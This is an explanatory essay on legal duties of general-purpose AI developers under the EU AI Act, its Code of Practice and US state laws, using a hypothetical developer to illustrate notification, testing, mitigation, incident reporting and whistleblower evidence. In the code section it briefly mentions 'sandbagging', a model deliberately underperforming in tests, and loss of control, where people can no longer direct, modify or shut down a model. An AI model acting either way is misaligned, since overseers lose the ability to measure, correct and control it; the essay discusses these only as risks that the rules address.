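# Duties to Warn and Mitigate Harm for Developers of General-Purpose AI, and the Role of Whistleblowers in Enforcing Them

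## What the duties are and who holds the knowledge

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell the authorities, or people at risk, about a known danger. A duty to mitigate is a legal obligation to take steps that reduce a known or foreseeable danger. Since 2024 the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have written versions of these duties into law for the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawmakers still disagree about how far such duties should go. Breaches are also hard to prove, because the companies hold most of the relevant facts. Employees who pass such facts to an authority, usually called whistleblowers, are one source of that evidence.

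### Models, developers and the companies that build on them

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other companies can build into their own systems. The models behind chatbots are the familiar example. One model can write code, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, and a bank or a hospital software firm can build a product on it.

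The developer is the company that trains the model. The AI Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the developer from three kinds of company further down the chain. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, as a start-up might to make it better at legal advice. An integrator embeds the model in a product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and a deployer uses the finished product in its work. One large company can play all of these roles. It is still unsettled how much a fine-tuner must change a model before it counts as the provider of a new one.

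The distinction matters because the developer chooses the training data and builds in the safeguards, while the deployer decides who uses the system and whether a person checks the output. Some dangers also exist before anyone has chosen a use for the model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a system that evaluates job candidates, which is risky because of how an employer uses it, with the underlying model, which may be dangerous because of its capabilities. The AI Act calls large-scale danger of the second kind "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on the developer of a model that poses it.

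### Five duties

A hypothetical developer, Tolland, plans to release a model on 1 April. On 3 March, in an automated test, a version of the model without its usual refusals writes a working attack on a control program that many water utilities use. No utility has been harmed. What Tolland now owes, and to whom, depends on which duty is meant, and people debating the issue often conflate the different duties.

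The duty to notify requires Tolland to tell an authority that a model above a certain threshold of size or capability exists, regardless of the attack code. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this duty separately from risk assessment and mitigation and from incident reporting. In the EU the main threshold is 10^25 operations of training computation, and as Teichmann points out, developers know whether they have crossed it. An authority that suspects a breach can check its own files for a notification, but to confirm the breach it also needs the amount of computation and the date on which Tolland knew the model would pass the threshold. Those facts are in Tolland's training logs and budgets, although a cloud company that rented out the chips would also have billing records.

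The duty to assess requires a developer to look for risks in its model. Tolland did so when it ran the test of 3 March. If it had not, the breach would be an omission, and an authority would want to see which tests Tolland ran, the prompts and scoring rules it used, the version of the model it tested, and the raw outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, lists this material among the things an auditor may need from inside a company. Testing the public product is a poor substitute, because a released model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. For this reason, the proposal also lists access to versions with minimal safeguards.

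Kierans and colleagues borrow the phrase "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" from research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A developer that overlooks a risk in this way, by avoiding a test because it expects a bad result, leaves even less evidence because it has no result to hand over. An investigator would have to learn of the meeting where someone proposed the test and someone else dropped it.

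Tolland could test the model thoroughly and still breach the duty to mitigate by releasing it unchanged. Mitigation might mean training the model to refuse more reliably, monitoring accounts for attack code, selling only to vetted customers, or postponing the 1 April release. How much mitigation is enough depends on the duty of care, the standard of conduct the law requires to avoid harm to others. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the tug's owner was still in breach because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. By that reasoning, Tolland could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors release similar models.

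To prove such a breach, an authority would have to show what Tolland knew, what fixes its staff considered, what those fixes would have cost and who decided against them. That evidence would be in board minutes, approval emails and the message threads in which staff escalated the finding, all of which are inside the company. An outsider who gets the released model to write attack code has useful evidence because it shows that the safeguards fail, but it does not establish that anyone at Tolland knew.

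The duty to report incidents applies only once an incident has occurred. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The test of 3 March led to none of these, so on this definition Tolland has nothing to report. (The US state laws use the term "critical safety incident" and have a different list.) Suppose, though, that Tolland releases the model and in June a criminal uses it to wreck a utility's pumps. The utility and the police would know what was damaged and when. Tolland would have the conversation logs that tie the attack to its model, unless the attacker worked through another company's product, in which case that company may hold some of the evidence.

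The duty to warn people in danger is separate from any duty to report to an authority. In March, the warning would go to the maker of the control program and the utilities that run it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommends that details of a concrete vulnerability go first to those who can fix it, before any wider disclosure. Other developers may also need a warning, because a trick that defeats the safeguards of one language model often works on others. In other cases, the person in danger is someone whom a chatbot user has threatened. It is fairly easy to prove that a warning was never given, since the utility can testify that it didn't receive one, but much harder to prove that Tolland knew whom to warn and when it learned this.

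### The date on which the company became aware

Reporting deadlines usually run from the moment a company learns something. New York's law, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, starts the reporting period when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

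Suppose the attack disables the pumps on 8 June. That night an automated filter at Tolland flags the attacker's account, along with four thousand others. An analyst opens the conversation on 11 June and writes to a colleague that it looks like the water case in the news. The colleague asks for a second look. The team is sure by 19 June, and a committee of managers formally classes the event as an incident on 24 June. Tolland then reports that date as the day it became aware.

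No one at Tolland needs to have lied. The clock could have started on any of at least four dates, and an outsider can see only the date of the damage and the date of the report. New York's "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder for a company to delay the clock by postponing the committee meeting. But the authority must show what the analyst had read by 11 June and that it was enough for a reasonable belief. It may also have to argue that the analyst's belief counts as the company's, since a company learns things through its staff, who rarely all learn something on the same day.

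*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from the law-firm alliance act legal, relays the Commission's reasoning that the signs leading up to a serious incident are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a provider becomes aware of the incident. The Commission therefore wants providers to document such signs continuously, before anything has gone wrong. Without such records, a routine that deletes chat messages after thirty days could remove the only written proof of what happened on 11 June, although the analyst and the colleague would still remember it.

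### Four ways the facts come out

The simplest source is the company's own report. It can be quick and draw on everything the company knows, but the company chooses what to include. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting works better when the reporting party also wants the risk solved, or when there are incentives such as safe harbors, which shield those who report from some penalties. Tolland might gladly report a stolen model but be less willing to report a finding that would delay the model's release.

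An authority can also demand the facts through an inspection or a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce documents or testify. In the EU, this authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation, including details of the development process, ready for the AI Office to request. The office's power to compel developers dates from 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that officials first require documents and can then evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, they may question the developer about its internal testing and safeguards before the evaluation. They may also appoint independent experts to carry it out and request access that extends to source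 code.

Such powers work best when the official knows what to ask for. A request for every cyberattack test from the first week of March would turn up Tolland's result, while a general request for documentation might yield only a tidy summary. Compulsion can also come very late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts how tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm of smoking while the companies publicly stressed uncertainty. Litigation brought the evidence out only after decades of a public health crisis.

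Outside evaluators and auditors can get access to a developer's non-public information. An evaluator typically tests the model, whereas the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. Testing by government institutes in the UK and the US has found safety issues before release, which the developers then addressed. But access usually depends on a private contract, and the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Researchers without a contract can be worse off. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates asked in March 2024 for legal protection for independent evaluation.

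An audit proves less when the auditor has to take more on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. If an auditor at a lower level asked Tolland for its cyber tests and received all but one, the auditor might have no way of noticing that one was missing.

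An insider might notice. Insiders are current or former employees or contractors with non-public knowledge of the developer's conduct, such as the analyst who read the conversation on 11 June. They can tell an official that a document exists, roughly when it was written and who received it, and the official can then ask for it by name. But a tester may see an alarming result and never hear that another team has fixed the problem, so an authority usually has to check an insider's account against records. Brundage and colleagues argue that misleading statements and dangerous practices become less likely when staff believe the law will protect them if they speak to the government.

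### Whistleblowers, retaliation and protected disclosures

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing, or in some definitions a serious danger, to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Retaliation is punishment for the report, and can include dismissal, demotion, a bad performance review, a lawsuit or deliberate hostility at work. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Many reports that people would call whistleblowing are not protected.

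*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds that whistleblowers tend to be protected only if their report concerns a subject the law covers and goes through the channel the law specifies. Laws require a specific channel partly because the information can be dangerous or commercially sensitive. If Tolland's tester sends the March result to a designated authority, the public does not learn how to attack a water utility. Posting the same output online would publish a working attack, and many laws would not protect the tester for doing so.

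The condition on a report's subject can be harder to meet, because existing whistleblower laws in many sectors concentrate on violations of law. A developer might release a model in breach of its own safety framework, the written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks, without breaking any law, unless a statute makes the framework binding. For that reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk as well.

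Lawmakers also have to decide whom whistleblower protections should cover. Most private-sector protections apply to employees, and extending them to contractors and other third parties would require developers to set up more reporting channels. If Tolland had hired its tester through an outside firm, the tester could send an accurate report to the right authority and still lose the contract with no legal remedy.

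## Europe's dispute over regulating general-purpose models, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the Commission's proposal, would ban certain practices, set requirements for "high-risk" systems and add transparency rules for systems that interact with people (Article 1). A system counted as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. A model that could do both of these and much else had no particular purpose, and the proposal had no chapter for such models. It addressed them most directly in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force of its own, which asked suppliers of "pre-trained models", among others, to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies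 that built on them.

### How models came into the law

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, then had to agree on a text. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromises. Slovenia's draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), excluded general-purpose systems from the law, so selling one would trigger none of the Act's requirements. A company that put such a system to a regulated use would legally become its provider. For example, a bank that built a credit scorer on someone else's model would have been responsible for training data it had never seen.

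France reversed this six months later. Its May 2022 draft, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the EU, 2022), applied much of the high-risk regime to any general-purpose system that "may be used" in a high-risk way. Developers would have had to manage risks, govern their training data, keep technical documentation, write instructions, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as any developer that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

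The governments' common position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept this structure, but the duties would start only once the Commission had adopted further rules adapting them to general-purpose systems. National ambassadors agreed on the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the position on 6 December.

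The Council's test was hard to apply sensibly. Almost any general-purpose system could be used in a high-risk way, and Microsoft objected in its recommendations to the negotiators, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), that the Council had in effect classed all such systems as high-risk. Yet a developer might also have avoided all the duties by including a sentence in its instructions.

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). Its amendments, published on EUR-Lex, placed duties on developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. These duties would apply before anyone had built a product on the model. Under a new Article 28b, a developer would have to show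 that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have to document the risks it could not remove, involve independent experts in its evaluations and register the model in an EU database. Open-source models would be covered too. Article 28b came close to imposing a duty to notify, but it did not require developers to report incidents.

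### The three governments' paper and the December compromise

In the autumn of 2023 Spain held the Council presidency and sought a compromise that would impose light duties on every model and heavier ones on the most capable. The talks stalled on 10 November, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, when Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach. The three governments circulated a joint paper eight days later, Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

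In a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card describing each model's capabilities and limits, with details such as its number of parameters and the results of studies on bias. An AI governance body could check that developers applied the cards, and other companies could report a developer that broke the code. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, if developers had repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements and an impact assessment had then been carried out.

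The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, attacked the plan in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). It pointed out that developers already published model cards without any outside check. It also argued that codes had a poor record, since the Commission could do nothing to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. These are fair criticisms of the plan as it stood, because a developer that published a thin model card and ignored the rest of the code would have faced no penalty for an unspecified time.

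Spain responded with the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November. Every developer would have to evaluate and document its model. The upper tier would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Their developers would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The proposal kept codes, but as a way for developers to demonstrate that they met their legal duties. A developer that chose not to follow an approved code would have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

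The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced a deal on 9 December, after three days of talks. The deal kept the two tiers, and the final text lowered the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. The US state laws later settled on 10^26. Member states approved the details on 2 February 2024, as Kroet reported in *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act* (2024), and the Act entered into force that August. Articles 51 to 55 contain the duties on developers. Parliament had won binding duties on the model itself, while the three governments had won a large role for codes, though as a way to comply with the law and no longer as a substitute for it.

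### The case for duties on the developer

Much of the argument for these duties concerns who can find and fix a fault. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a model can restrict what the tool does, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The Future of Life Institute argued that if the data are biased, discriminatory outputs will increase whatever the product's maker does. Parliament gave a similar reason in its recitals, citing the downstream company's lack of control over the model's development and the resulting imbalance of power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute also insisted on requirements for foundation models.

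Microsoft replied that the developer lacks equally important knowledge, because it will not foresee many of the specific uses of its model and only the company deploying it can. Parliament had conceded nearly the same point in another recital, which describes deployers as best placed to understand how a high-risk system will be used in practice. Developers and deployers each know things the other does not, which is a good argument for giving each company duties that match what it can know.

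Microsoft's proposed amendment went further. It would have replaced "reasonably foreseeable" risks in Article 28b with "identified" risks. Suppose Tolland, the hypothetical developer whose model wrote an attack on water utilities, had never run the test that revealed this. Under Parliament's wording, an authority could argue that Tolland should have foreseen the danger, but Microsoft's wording would let Tolland answer that it had identified no such risk. Tolland could therefore reduce its duty to mitigate by testing less.

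A flaw in a model also passes into every product built on it. The Future of Life Institute called foundation models a "single failure point". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which speaks for some 45,000 enterprises, wanted requirements on the developers of foundation models because its members would otherwise carry the burden. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) denied that reach is a measure of danger, since millions of people might use one model for trivial tasks while a handful of decision-makers in a critical sector could do large-scale harm with another. That is a sound objection to deciding which models need strict rules by counting their users. But if ten thousand products share a flaw, one repair by the developer is still cheaper and more reliable than ten thousand workarounds.

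Downstream firms also struggle to test for such flaws because they see little of the model. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models, observed that developers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts, so small customers have little power to demand more information. To remedy this, it proposed a public report on each model's data, computing power, capabilities, risks and evaluations.

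The three governments accepted that information had to be passed down the chain and offered model cards for this purpose. Google was willing to disclose how it conducts red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave, but not the results, because a published list of vulnerabilities would help attackers and expose trade secrets. That concern applies much less to confidential disclosure to an authority, which the Spanish draft required for serious incidents.

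### The case against

The broadest objection to regulating general-purpose models is that risk depends on use. France, Germany and Italy wrote that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", and Google wanted general-purpose systems to be regulated only where companies deploy them for high-risk purposes. The objection is plainly right for many harms, such as the unfair screening of job applicants, because no developer can make an employer use a hiring tool fairly.

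The Future of Life Institute responded by pointing to a different class of harm. Few other products, it wrote, can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens. A criminal who wants such instructions won't register as the deployer of a high-risk system, so rules on deployers cannot constrain that person. The developer, however, can train the model to refuse. Google's own paper gives some support to this view. Google argued against user counts on the grounds that risk comes from harmful capabilities that are already present, and capabilities are a property of the model.

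The cost of compliance may be negligible for Google but a serious burden for a start-up. The French developer Mistral AI complained loudly of this during the negotiations, and the three governments wanted fewer administrative burdens so that "European players can emerge". In response, Stanford CRFM informally estimated the cost of its own proposal. Of the sixteen items in its basic transparency report, it rated thirteen as "minimal" cost, because developers already gather the information for their own business, and three as "some" cost: the sources of the training data, a summary of the data, and risks with their mitigations. The estimate left out legal fees, which is a large omission because legal advice costs a small firm nearly as much as a big one. The centre could not confidently estimate the cost of the duties for the upper tier, which matters for severe risks, but expected it to be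 small compared with the cost of building such a model.

Small companies had interests on both sides of this dispute, since those that develop models benefit from light duties, while those that buy models benefit when suppliers have to test and document them. Tiered duties are one way to reconcile these interests, and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid defended them because they would let competitors to the major companies grow without onerous restrictions. It is therefore odd that the three governments opposed a two-tier system while asking for a model card from every developer, and their paper gives no reason for this.

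Google's most detailed criticism concerned the computing threshold. Two models trained with the same amount of computation would land in the same tier, even if one was much safer because its developer had checked its data carefully and kept testing for safety. Better training methods also let developers reach a given performance with less computation, so a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. Google preferred to test what models can do, as crash tests do for cars, although it admitted that such tests were not yet well established. Stanford CRFM also disliked a computing threshold, but it proposed counting customers and downstream applications, which Google considered just as poor a measure.

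Defenders of the threshold can accept most of this. Computation is a practical measure because a developer knows the figure before release, when nobody can yet count customers. The Council of the EU's November draft also used the threshold only to establish a presumption of systemic risk. A developer above it could argue that its model posed no such risk, and the Commission could designate a model below it.

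Later events supported Google on the narrower point. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Yet the model performed close to the best American ones of its day. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to learn what the model can do, whereas the developer of a model above the threshold has to notify the Commission.

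The last objection came from developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot see what they ask of it, close their account or withdraw the model. Microsoft asked Parliament to exempt models that were not commercially deployed from several parts of Article 28b, including quality management and registration. The requested exemptions did not include the clause on assessing and mitigating risks, which seems right, because an open-weight developer can test its model before release as well as any other developer can. It may even have more reason to, since it cannot correct a mistake afterwards and, as Google noted, some forms of release allow users to remove the built-in safety filters.

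Incident reporting is harder for open-weight developers. A company that runs its own chatbot has logs, while an open-weight developer may learn of an attack from the news. Stanford CRFM suggested that downstream companies declare which models they depend on, much as scientific papers cite their sources. This would help trace a model's use in registered products, but probably not its use by criminals. The final Act exempts open-weight developers from some general documentation duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

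### The code, Meta's refusal and the AI Omnibus

The dispute then moved to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet their duties. About a thousand participants helped draft it, and the drafting overran its deadline of 2 May 2025. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the code. Nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies. Google had complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers, and the Commission maintained that everyone had an equal chance to contribute. Both sides had an interest in their version, but the separate workshops show that developers had a channel to the drafters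 that other participants lacked.

The Commission published the code in July 2025, and Meta refused to sign it. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Most of the other leading Western developers signed, including Mistral, whose complaints had been so influential in 2023. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the theory that only the largest firms can tolerate the rules, although a signature doesn't show what compliance costs.

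The Future of Life Institute had warned that companies could simply ignore a voluntary code, and Meta, one of the richest, declined to sign this one. If the three governments' plan had become law, Meta would then have faced few requirements beyond a model card. Under the Act, Meta has the same legal duties as if it had signed, but it has to show by other means that it complies, and the AI Office has to judge a method that Meta chose itself.

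A broader retreat began in late 2025, when the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. Parliament voted for its own changes to the proposal in March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The adopted law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as machines. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office's powers over developers took effect in August 2026 as planned. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that these include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

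In 2023, the critics wanted the Act to regulate high-risk uses and leave the models to codes. Until the end of 2027, nearly the reverse applies. The EU can enforce the duties on models, but the main requirements for high-risk uses are on hold, and only the bans and transparency rules apply to what companies do with AI. Regulators' concerns have also shifted toward the models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions risks to European cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control as matters of recent public attention. Both depend more on a model's capabilities than on the purpose for which a customer bought it.

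One idea from the three governments' paper survived almost intact. They had wanted companies to have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the AI Office now runs a dedicated channel for firms that build on a model to report suspected breaches by its developer. It is less certain how strictly the office will enforce the rules. According to Wilson Sonsini, it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

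## What the EU AI Act and its code of practice require

The AI Act's duties for the developer of a very large model begin during training, and more apply as the company documents, tests, releases and monitors the model. The Act states most of these duties in a sentence or two, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail.

### The threshold and the notification

Under *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That comparison is hard to make before a model is finished, so the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission can amend. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group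 of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Suppose Tolland's managers approve a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations on 10 October. They know that day that the model will cross the threshold, so Tolland must notify the Commission by 24 October, although the run may not reach it until December.

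Tolland may attach arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite its size. It has to substantiate them, and if it fails to convince the Commission, the extra duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

The word "exceptionally" may become inaccurate as more models cross the threshold. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, and they assumed that only five to fifteen companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or create a fast way to contest the presumption. Otherwise the AI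 Office will spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier, or on reviewing many challenges to the presumption.

### Documentation and the four duties of Article 55

Article 53 covers general-purpose models of every size. The developer must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, describing how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must give companies that build on the model a separate account of the model's capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

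Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, including by red-teaming them; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure.

The Act covers mitigation only briefly. Developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from developing, selling and using the model. The provision does not specify how much mitigation is enough, or set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. Read literally, it would let a developer comply by making a grave danger slightly less grave. The AI Office would no doubt reject that reading, but it would have to find a standard outside the provision.

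For most of the leading developers, that standard is the code, at least until a European standards body adopts a harmonised standard, a technical standard requested by the European Commission. A developer that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the duties that standard covers. Following the code carries less weight, and the Commission states in the code that doing so is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, because fines are for breaches of the Act and for defying the Commission's requests. A signatory that departs from the code can still try to show that it met Article 55 in another way.

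### What the code requires before release

The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must examine, even if one seems unlikely. A model might help people build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable large-scale cyberattacks, or manipulate whole populations or powerful decision-makers. People might also lose control of the model, so that they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

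Each signatory then writes a safety framework. For each of the four risks, the framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when the company's models will reach the next tier. If Tolland notified the Commission on 24 October, its managers would have to approve the framework by 21 November and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. They must review it at least once a year after the model's release, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

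The tests must reveal the model's full capabilities. Testers must be at least as good at drawing these out as the criminals who might misuse the model, and they must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Tolland's test of 3 March, on a version without the usual refusals, is the kind of test the code calls for.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, and they must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reads the code as calling for such tests on each new frontier model and at least every six months for a company's most capable models. The code suggests that twenty business days are enough for most tests, so an evaluator who started on 3 March would finish just before Tolland's release on 1 April.

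A developer can skip the outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is no more dangerous than an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. The second is when it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, for example after a public call open for twenty business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could matter a good deal because, as Christoph notes, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

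After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access and may not take legal action against those who follow certain rules. Signatories can block publication of a finding for no more than thirty business days, unless a longer delay is necessary, for instance because publication would increase the risk. This provides some of the protection that independent researchers asked for in 2024, but only for evaluators the developer selects, using criteria it must publish.

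The developer must also send the AI Office a model report by the day of release, justifying its view that the risks are acceptable and describing the conditions under which that view would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Tolland would therefore have to disclose the result of 3 March. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to fifteen business days later.

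### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

A developer that signs the code decides for itself whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote, and may release the model only if they are. The risk tiers in those criteria must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or its safeguards fail. If the risks are unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

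Suppose Tolland's framework puts any model that can write a working attack on an industrial control system into its second cyber tier. The 3 March result puts the new model in that tier. Tolland could postpone the release or sell only to vetted customers. It could also train the model to refuse more firmly, test it again, conclude that it refuses reliably, and go ahead with the release on 1 April. Neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to approve the release first, though the office receives the model report and can challenge it later.

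This arrangement is defensible because the developer knows its model best and regulators have no agreed scale of AI risk to apply instead. But the company that profits from the release also defines the risk tiers. It could set the tier its model has not yet reached so high that no model will reach it in the next few years.

The code protects against this mainly by requiring the company to write its criteria down, justify them and show them to the AI Office. Any later change needs a version number, a date and an explanation. If Tolland rewrote its second tier in mid-March to require attacks on two different kinds of control system, an official could compare the date of the change with the date of the test. To find out whether someone had proposed the change because of the test, the official would have to hear from the people in the discussion or see their messages.

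### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Developers must report a serious incident, an event that leads to one of the harms the Act lists, "without undue delay". Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, but the code sets fixed deadlines for its signatories, which apply "save in exceptional circumstances".

| What the model led to, or probably led to | Listed in the Act's definition? | First report due within |
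|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

A developer has ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid. This is presumably because an attack on infrastructure can spread while officials wait, and because it often takes longer to connect a death to a model.

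The code's five-day reporting category goes beyond the Act's definition of a serious incident. Signatories have promised to report the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, even if the theft hasn't yet hurt anyone. The theft itself might count as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't settle the point. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that it owes no report until someone uses the stolen model to do damage, when it would be too late to recover the copy.

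The reporting periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In the wrecked pumps case, Tolland's analyst noticed the connection on 11 June, and a committee formally classed the event as an incident on 24 June. Depending on which date counts, the first report was due on 13 June or 26 June. The code supports the earlier date, since it requires a report even when the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

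Tolland could also dispute the category. If the utility replaced its pumps within a week, the disruption was arguably not irreversible, and the event might count as property damage. Tolland would then have fifteen days from 11 June to report, so the deadline would again be 26 June.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within sixty days of the resolution. According to the legal news service MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, the Commission has published a template intended to make these reports more consistent and transparent.

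Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reporting to national authorities may be harder in some member states than in others. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states.

A company may fear that a report will be used against it. The code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. For developers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, the only deadline is "without undue delay". The AI Office would probably still judge them by the code's reporting periods, but it would have to defend that choice if a company challenged it.

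Signatories do not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can still require a signatory to update its model report, so the AI Office may learn of it, though not by a fixed deadline.

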